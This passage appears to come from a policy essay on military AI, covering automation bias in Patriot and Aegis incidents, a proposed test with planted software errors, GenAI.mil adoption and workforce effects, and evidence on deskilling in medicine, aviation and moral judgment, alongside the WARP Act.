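Crews also lacked practice. An Army briefing that year said that training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

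Distrust can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that its improvements combined changes to hardware, software and procedures.

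According to Hawley, by 2017 crews practised situations like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications, and the chain of command had added checks before firing. But the Army had not made training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script.

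### Testing trust in an exercise

The West Point participants had only seconds for each first answer, but the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. Patriot crews, by contrast, had to stay alert through what their commanding general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Cadets got course credit for finishing, whether or not their answers were right, and no superior was demanding more targets. Real consequences might make people check the system's advice more carefully, or make them afraid to overrule it.

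The advice also differed from that of a good military tool, which is right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Participants could also check the algorithm's advice against a picture, whereas the Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name had little to check the machine's advice against. The researchers tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they notice something the algorithm has missed.

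A military exercise could test much of this if its organisers planted errors in the software's output. They would make a small share of the recommendations wrong in ways the crew could discover from the information available. One error might be a target based on an outdated database entry, like the school in Minab. Another might be a missile launcher missing from the software's list. Airport security does something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them.

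The organisers would also need to include some correct recommendations that look odd. Otherwise a crew that rejected every odd-looking recommendation would get a perfect score, and the test would fail to detect algorithm aversion. Crews should know that the exercise contains errors, but not where they are.

The system would record each acceptance and refusal, how long each decision took and what evidence the crew opened. In a sample of cases, the crew would also give their own answer before seeing the machine's. Because the organisers planted the errors, they would know which refusals were right.

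Other crews would run the same scenario without the tool, which would show whether the tool causes mistakes that crews wouldn't otherwise make. The crews should then swap, so that half use the tool first, unlike in the first DASH event. The test would also show how well crews that normally rely on the tool can still work without it.

The main difficulty is sample size. With 30 planted errors, a measured miss rate of 18 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. To reliably distinguish a rate of 8 percent from one of 18, roughly the gap between the cadets and the civilians, organisers would need about 180 planted errors for each group. If they put all of those errors in one short exercise, crews would soon learn to distrust every recommendation. If only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, each group has to review about 3,600 recommendations, or 300 for each of 12 crews.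 In practice the number would be higher, because members of the same crew tend to make similar mistakes. No single exercise is likely to be big enough, but a headquarters that holds exercises regularly, as the XVIII Airborne Corps did while developing Maven, could combine the results of several.

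## GenAI.mil, staff posts and soldiers' skills

GenAI.mil, a website that gives the Department of War's personnel access to commercial language models, is the military AI that American servicemembers are most likely to use. Few will work at a Patriot console or approve a target in Maven, but most write reports, evaluations and emails. With GenAI.mil, the "empower, not replace" principle also applies to clerks, planners and contract officers, whose posts are easier to cut than a pilot's.

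### What the platform offers

The War Department (2025) opened GenAI.mil to its military personnel, civilians and contractors on 9 December 2025. The first model was a government version of Google's Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Department certified the tools for sensitive but unclassified material and plans to put similar models on its secret and top secret networks.

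Users can ask a model questions, upload documents for it to summarise, and build agents for recurring tasks. They had built more than 100,000 agents by spring. Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, cited writing a job description as a typical simple use. Hegseth told the workforce at the launch that he expected every member to log in and start using it immediately, and that AI "should be your teammate". DefenseScoop reported that the Navy went further and made GenAI.mil its "mandated platform".

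### How many people use it

The most widely repeated figure for the platform's growth, from 80,000 to 1.5 million daily users in six months, comes from remarks Michael made on 12 June 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he said that there had been 80,000 AI users in December and that one and a half million people were now "using AI every day". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* later repeated this as 1.5 million daily users.

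The word "daily" is almost certainly wrong. In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million of them seemed to use it "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Mazol also dated the 80,000 differently. He said they were people using any generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025, before GenAI.mil existed.

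The Department's count of prompts supports the same conclusion. In May it reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user since the launch, or about 350,000 prompts a day across all users. If 1.5 million people used it daily, they would enter at least 1.5 million prompts a day, more than four times that average. Use was rising, but probably not fast enough to reach that level in three weeks.

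There is better evidence for growth in the number of people who have tried the platform. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported that it passed one million unique users within two months, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had 1.7 million by the end of August, in a workforce of three million. But Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, relayed a higher official claim in the same week as Mazol's remarks. The total number of people who have used the platform can't be lower than the number who used it in one week, so the officials must have been counting different things or one of them was mistaken.

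### From 160 hours to ten minutes

Another well-known figure, a Navy planning task cut from 160 hours to ten minutes, is real but unrelated to GenAI.mil. It comes from the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025), published the day GenAI.mil opened. The task was submarine schedule planning at General Dynamics Electric Boat, a private shipbuilder that was testing Ship OS, a system that runs on Palantir's software. The planners therefore worked for a contractor, not the Navy.

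The Navy counted 160 "manual hours", or four weeks' work for one person. It did not publish how long planners then spent checking the schedule, how often they changed it, or what they did with the four weeks. In the same announcement, it said Portsmouth Naval Shipyard had cut its reviews of materials from weeks to under an hour.

Officials have made similar claims about tasks closer to ordinary staff work. Michael described a report to Congress that would take 200 staff hours by hand and five with AI. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

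Such savings are believable for searching, copying and first drafts, but harder to interpret when reading was part of the job. If reading the papers behind the report took 60 of the 200 hours, an officer who finishes in five hours has not read them. She can still sign the report without being able to vouch for much of it, and if a member of Congress asks her a question, she may only be able to repeat what the model wrote.

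### Where the saved time goes

The Navy has asked its people to track the time they save with AI. A memorandum in early spring 2026 told them how to measure it, and Justin Fanelli, the Navy department's chief technology officer, said they should make sure they are "reinvesting that divested time", according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy*. The memorandum also announced a contest that rewards the people who save the most time, regardless of how they use it.

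Shaele Baker, who handles purchasing at a Navy weapons range, built AI into her office's approval process and said that her small team could now operate "as if we were 30% larger". At that rate, a team of ten could do the work of 13, which would empower its members, or it could be cut to eight and do the same work as before. Baker described faster purchases and did not mention staff cuts. But her figure could be used to support either decision, and someone in a budget office usually makes it.

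Staff can see this too, which makes their reports of time saved unreliable. Contestants have a reason to exaggerate, while staff who fear for their posts have a reason to keep quiet. In *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, cites Anthropic research in which some employees hid their use of AI because they were afraid it would replace them. He also describes "workslop", poor AI-generated documents that managers then have to correct. A survey of the people who produce these documents would count the time they saved but miss the time their managers lost.

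### Civilian posts

In March 2025, Hegseth issued a memorandum on removing redundant steps through automation and other technology, and predicted "a reduction in the number of civilian full-time equivalent positions" (Military Times, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*, 2026). He expected the reduction to free resources for areas of greater need.

*Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Department lost about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, a tenth of the total. The watchdog is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Federal law requires the Secretary to analyse the likely effects before reducing planned civilian staffing. GAO found that some parts of the Department had done this analysis inconsistently, and that nobody had a plan to review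 the effects of the 2025 cuts.

The Department approved about 53,200 resignations under a scheme that kept paying people until the end of September, and a hiring freeze meant it hired roughly 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. AI does not explain the fall. Most of those who resigned had left before GenAI.mil opened, GAO does not name AI as a cause, and no public evidence shows that software took over their work. Officials reported strained capacity, which suggests that much of that work still needed doing.

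AI is more likely to affect whether the lost posts are restored. An office that lost two of its ten people and has since coped with Gemini's help will find it hard to argue for replacements. Nobody there was dismissed because of AI, so the Department could truthfully deny replacing anyone. The 2018 promise also does not clearly cover civilians, because "those who serve" can be read to mean only people in uniform.

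The Department lost about 7,600 information technology staff, then began recruiting hundreds of software engineers in July 2026 for terms of up to two years. The Navy wants to double its number of qualified data and AI engineers by the end of fiscal year 2029, according to The Decoder. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 AI bots already run autonomously at the agency, which buys and stores supplies for the forces.

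The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring.

### A Marine Corps tool that needs fewer Marines

*Inaugural Marine Corps AI Fellowship Advances Workforce, Applications* (Padeken, 2026), an official article, describes a programme in which Marines spend five months building AI tools for their own units. The article repeats the Corps' promise to augment Marines and not replace them, but it also credits one of the tools with "strong potential to reduce personnel requirements".

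Captain Stephen Steckler built that tool for the unit that tests new Marine Corps equipment for security flaws. Testers there spend much of their time trying well-known attacks. The tool works without a connection to outside networks and lets them run existing security programs by typing ordinary sentences. Steckler said the aim was to free operators for more complex problems, and the programme's leader, Christopher Paul, hoped they would use the time to think of new ways to break into the equipment.

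These statements are compatible because a personnel requirement is the number of people a task needs, and the Marine Corps can lower it without discharging anyone. Congress sets the size of each service every year, so a uniformed post cut from one unit normally moves to another. Civilian posts have no such protection. The promise to augment Marines is therefore fairly likely to hold for Marines as a group, although an individual Marine's speciality may shrink.

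According to the article, the tool also reduces training demands and has an overall accuracy of 93.3 percent. If that means about one result in 15 is wrong, a tester has to recognise the wrong ones. A unit that cuts people, training and testing time together keeps fewer people who can do that. Those cuts would also make the creative attacks Paul hopes for less likely, since people usually learn to invent new attacks by trying old ones first.

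### The Navy's smaller crews

The US Navy tried something similar with ships' crews in the 2000s. Under a policy called optimal manning, it sailed with fewer people and expected technology, better methods and help from shore to make up for the smaller crews. The crews of most ship types shrank between 2003 and 2012. GAO reviewed the results in *Navy Force Structure* (2017).

GAO cited a 2014 Navy study that found sailors were on duty 108 hours a week, when the Navy's standard allowed 81. Productive work took up 90 of those hours, against a standard of 70. Sailors made up the difference mainly by sleeping less, which could encourage a poor safety culture, according to the study. The Navy spent less on personnel, but higher maintenance costs offset the savings. Officials attributed those higher costs partly to the smaller crews.

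A crew that works 90 hours where the standard is 70 does the work of a crew 29 percent larger. Baker's purchasing team claimed almost the same gain, but from software. A commander who sees only the output of two such units can't tell which has better tools and which has tired people, so she has to count hours as well.

The comparison is limited because long deployments also added to the sailors' hours, the Navy had begun to restore crews by the time of the study, and software has improved since. But the Navy's newer littoral combat ships, designed around automation for a core crew of 40, had the same problem. GAO reported in 2014 that during the first ship's deployment to Singapore, sailors in key departments slept about six hours a day instead of the standard eight, even though the Navy had added ten people. The automation had removed less work than the staffing plan assumed.

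### Reid's competence line

Smaller staffs can also lose the ability to work without the software. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Dorothy Reid (2026) proposes that the Army decide deliberately which abilities it can do without. Reid writes that the Army needs to draw a "competence line" that sorts tasks into those that should move to machines, those that people and machines should do together, and those that soldiers must be able to do without a machine. Commanders would then train and test their soldiers accordingly.

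A hypothetical example, not Reid's own, is a battalion that has to resupply a forward company. Software can total the fuel and ammunition, and nobody needs to practise the addition. A planner can draft the order with a model. But if the enemy jams the network, a lieutenant still has to read a paper map, judge whether the trucks can get through before dawn and tell the drivers where to go. Under Reid's proposal, the battalion would test her on these skills with the software switched off.

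Reid's scheme has an advantage over a general warning about dependence because commanders have to name the skills. A unit that tries to practise everything by hand will practise nothing well. Reid also wants human judgment to guard against flawed AI output, which requires more training than it might seem. A planner who must catch mistakes in an AI-drafted order needs to know how to write one. Tasks shared with AI therefore require nearly as much training as unaided ones, and most staff work is likely to be shared.

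While the Army's doctrine writers were preparing a test, an AI tool relied on an outdated manual, and the mistake was caught only because the person using the tool was an expert, according to DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine*. Their director, Richard Creed, has people review every line a model produces, and said this works only if "your people know their business". Burke makes a similar point from his own heavy use of ChatGPT, which he finds best at improving a document that is already 95 percent finished. A writer who doesn't know the subject can't get the document that far.

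Today's experts learned their jobs before language models arrived. Junior officers learn what a good plan contains by summarising reports and drafting orders, and language models now do both. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, for example, answers questions about waivers that a new recruiter would otherwise have taken to a senior colleague. This saves both of them time, but the senior recruiter no longer hears what the new one has misunderstood.

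### Measured losses in medicine and flying

The best measurement of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight suspicious growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the software and some without. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the clinics introduced the software with those from the three months after.

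Before they had the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Patients may also have differed between the periods, although the fall remained after adjustment for several of their characteristics. Doctors using the software found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients. This comparison wasn't controlled either, but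 it gives no sign that the software had raised detection above the earlier level without it.

The nearest military equivalent is an analyst who searches drone video with Maven's yellow boxes, because both jobs consist of noticing something in a moving picture. For planning, a study of pilots is a closer match. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with various aids removed. The pilots still handled the aircraft well but had much more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If staff officers are similar, a planner who has relied on software for years will still type up an order correctly but will have more trouble working out what it should say.

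### Moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the worry from technical to moral skill in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). Drawing on Aristotle, she argues that people learn to act well much as they learn a craft, by practising repeatedly in real situations and seeing the results. A soldier has to notice what matters morally in a confused scene, judge whether the usual rule fits, and act under pressure. If machines take over the situations in which soldiers practise this, soldiers may never acquire the ability, even with good intentions and good classroom instruction.

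Her argument is most troubling for humans on the loop. These supervisors need better moral judgment than ordinary soldiers because they see only the hard cases and have little time. But they have had fewer chances to develop that judgment in a force that has automated the easier decisions.

Leaders across the forces already use language models to write evaluations and counselling statements, according to Burke, and some private-sector managers use them to avoid the emotional strain of giving honest feedback. Telling a sergeant that she isn't ready for promotion is a moral skill in Vallor's sense, and an officer who has a model write the message for him gets no better at it. But the old practice didn't reliably build this skill either. Burke cites research from 2015 which found that many leaders skipped the required counselling and invented the dates.

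Nobody seems to have measured moral deskilling among soldiers, so Vallor's argument rests on the analogy with other skills. Repeated combat can also damage moral judgment, through fear, exhaustion or the wish for revenge. Most soldiers in any generation never face the decisions she has in mind, and armies have long taught such judgment with exercises and historical cases. The analogy is still a good one. If experienced doctors can get worse within months at noticing a growth, people probably also get worse at noticing an injustice when they don't use that ability.

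### What the WARP Act would measure

Senators Kelly and Cotton want the Department to collect military evidence. Their bill, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or WARP Act, is the source of the skills assessment in the Senate committee's draft defence act. The bill does not define the "essential warfighter skills" that the Department would assess, and it had not become law by early December 2026.

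As introduced, the bill would require researchers to measure people's performance before they use AI, during routine use, and after the AI is taken away. They would also have to measure how long people take to recover their original proficiency, which the Polish study did not do. The Department would have to identify the jobs in which people are most at risk of losing skills that are hard to recover, and judge whether current training prepares people to work when systems fail or come under enemy attack.

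The baseline is the weak point because more than half the Department's workforce has already used GenAI.mil, and nobody can now measure the skills those people had before they first used it. Recruits could supply a new baseline for some jobs. The bill also calls for comparisons with personnel who do equivalent work without AI, but Hegseth has told everyone to use it, and those who still don't may differ from those who do in other ways. Controlled experiments would solve this, since researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without AI, but the bill only provides that the research "may include" them.

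The timetable is also tight. The assessment need not begin until August 2027, but the first report would be due a year after enactment. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, that report could have covered as little as four months of work. A fuller report on long-term studies would follow two years later. The bill lists cognitive, operational and manual skills, along with overconfidence in machines and loss of trust in one's own judgment. It does not list moral skill, though a study of decisions under pressure could include it.

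### The case for letting skills go

Armies have always dropped old skills. Few soldiers today can shoe a horse or send Morse code, and their forces are not weaker for it. Soldiers who spend hours keeping up a skill that machines perform better have less time for other things, so a force that protected every skill would be badly prepared in other ways. On this view, deskilling is a normal part of progress that looks like a loss to people who were good at the old method.

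The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning made it seem unnecessary. It resumed in 2015 because officers worried about attacks on the satellites. Critics of AI can cite this reversal, but supporters can reply that the Navy managed without the skill for more than fifteen years and could restore it from books when it wanted to. How fast a force can get a skill back matters most, so the senators were right to make recovery time one of their measures. A midshipman can learn to use a sextant in a few weeks, but rebuilding a generation of experienced planners would take much longer.

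Staff skills also differ from star navigation because people need them to use the new tool safely. A navigator can use satellite positioning without a sextant, but a planner has to understand plans to catch a language model's errors, because its wrong answers are as well written as its right ones. The argument from progress is therefore strong for skills that a reliable machine has made redundant, such as adding up fuel, but weak for skills that people need to check an unreliable machine.

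AI's ability to teach gives supporters a better argument. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class, and in less time. The researchers tested the students straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered later. Still, a lieutenant with such a tutor could write far more practice plans than any instructor has time to mark.

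Whether this happens seems to depend on the tool's design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students one of two AI assistants, or none, while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose assistant gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answers did 127 percent better in practice, and scored about the same in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

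The harmful version is the one most like office software, because people at work want the answer and their superiors want it quickly. By June 2026 about 50,000 people had signed up for training on GenAI.mil, one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list. Even a good course in using the models would not teach a young officer to write the plan herself. Her commander would have to ask her separately to write it without them, and accept that this takes longer.
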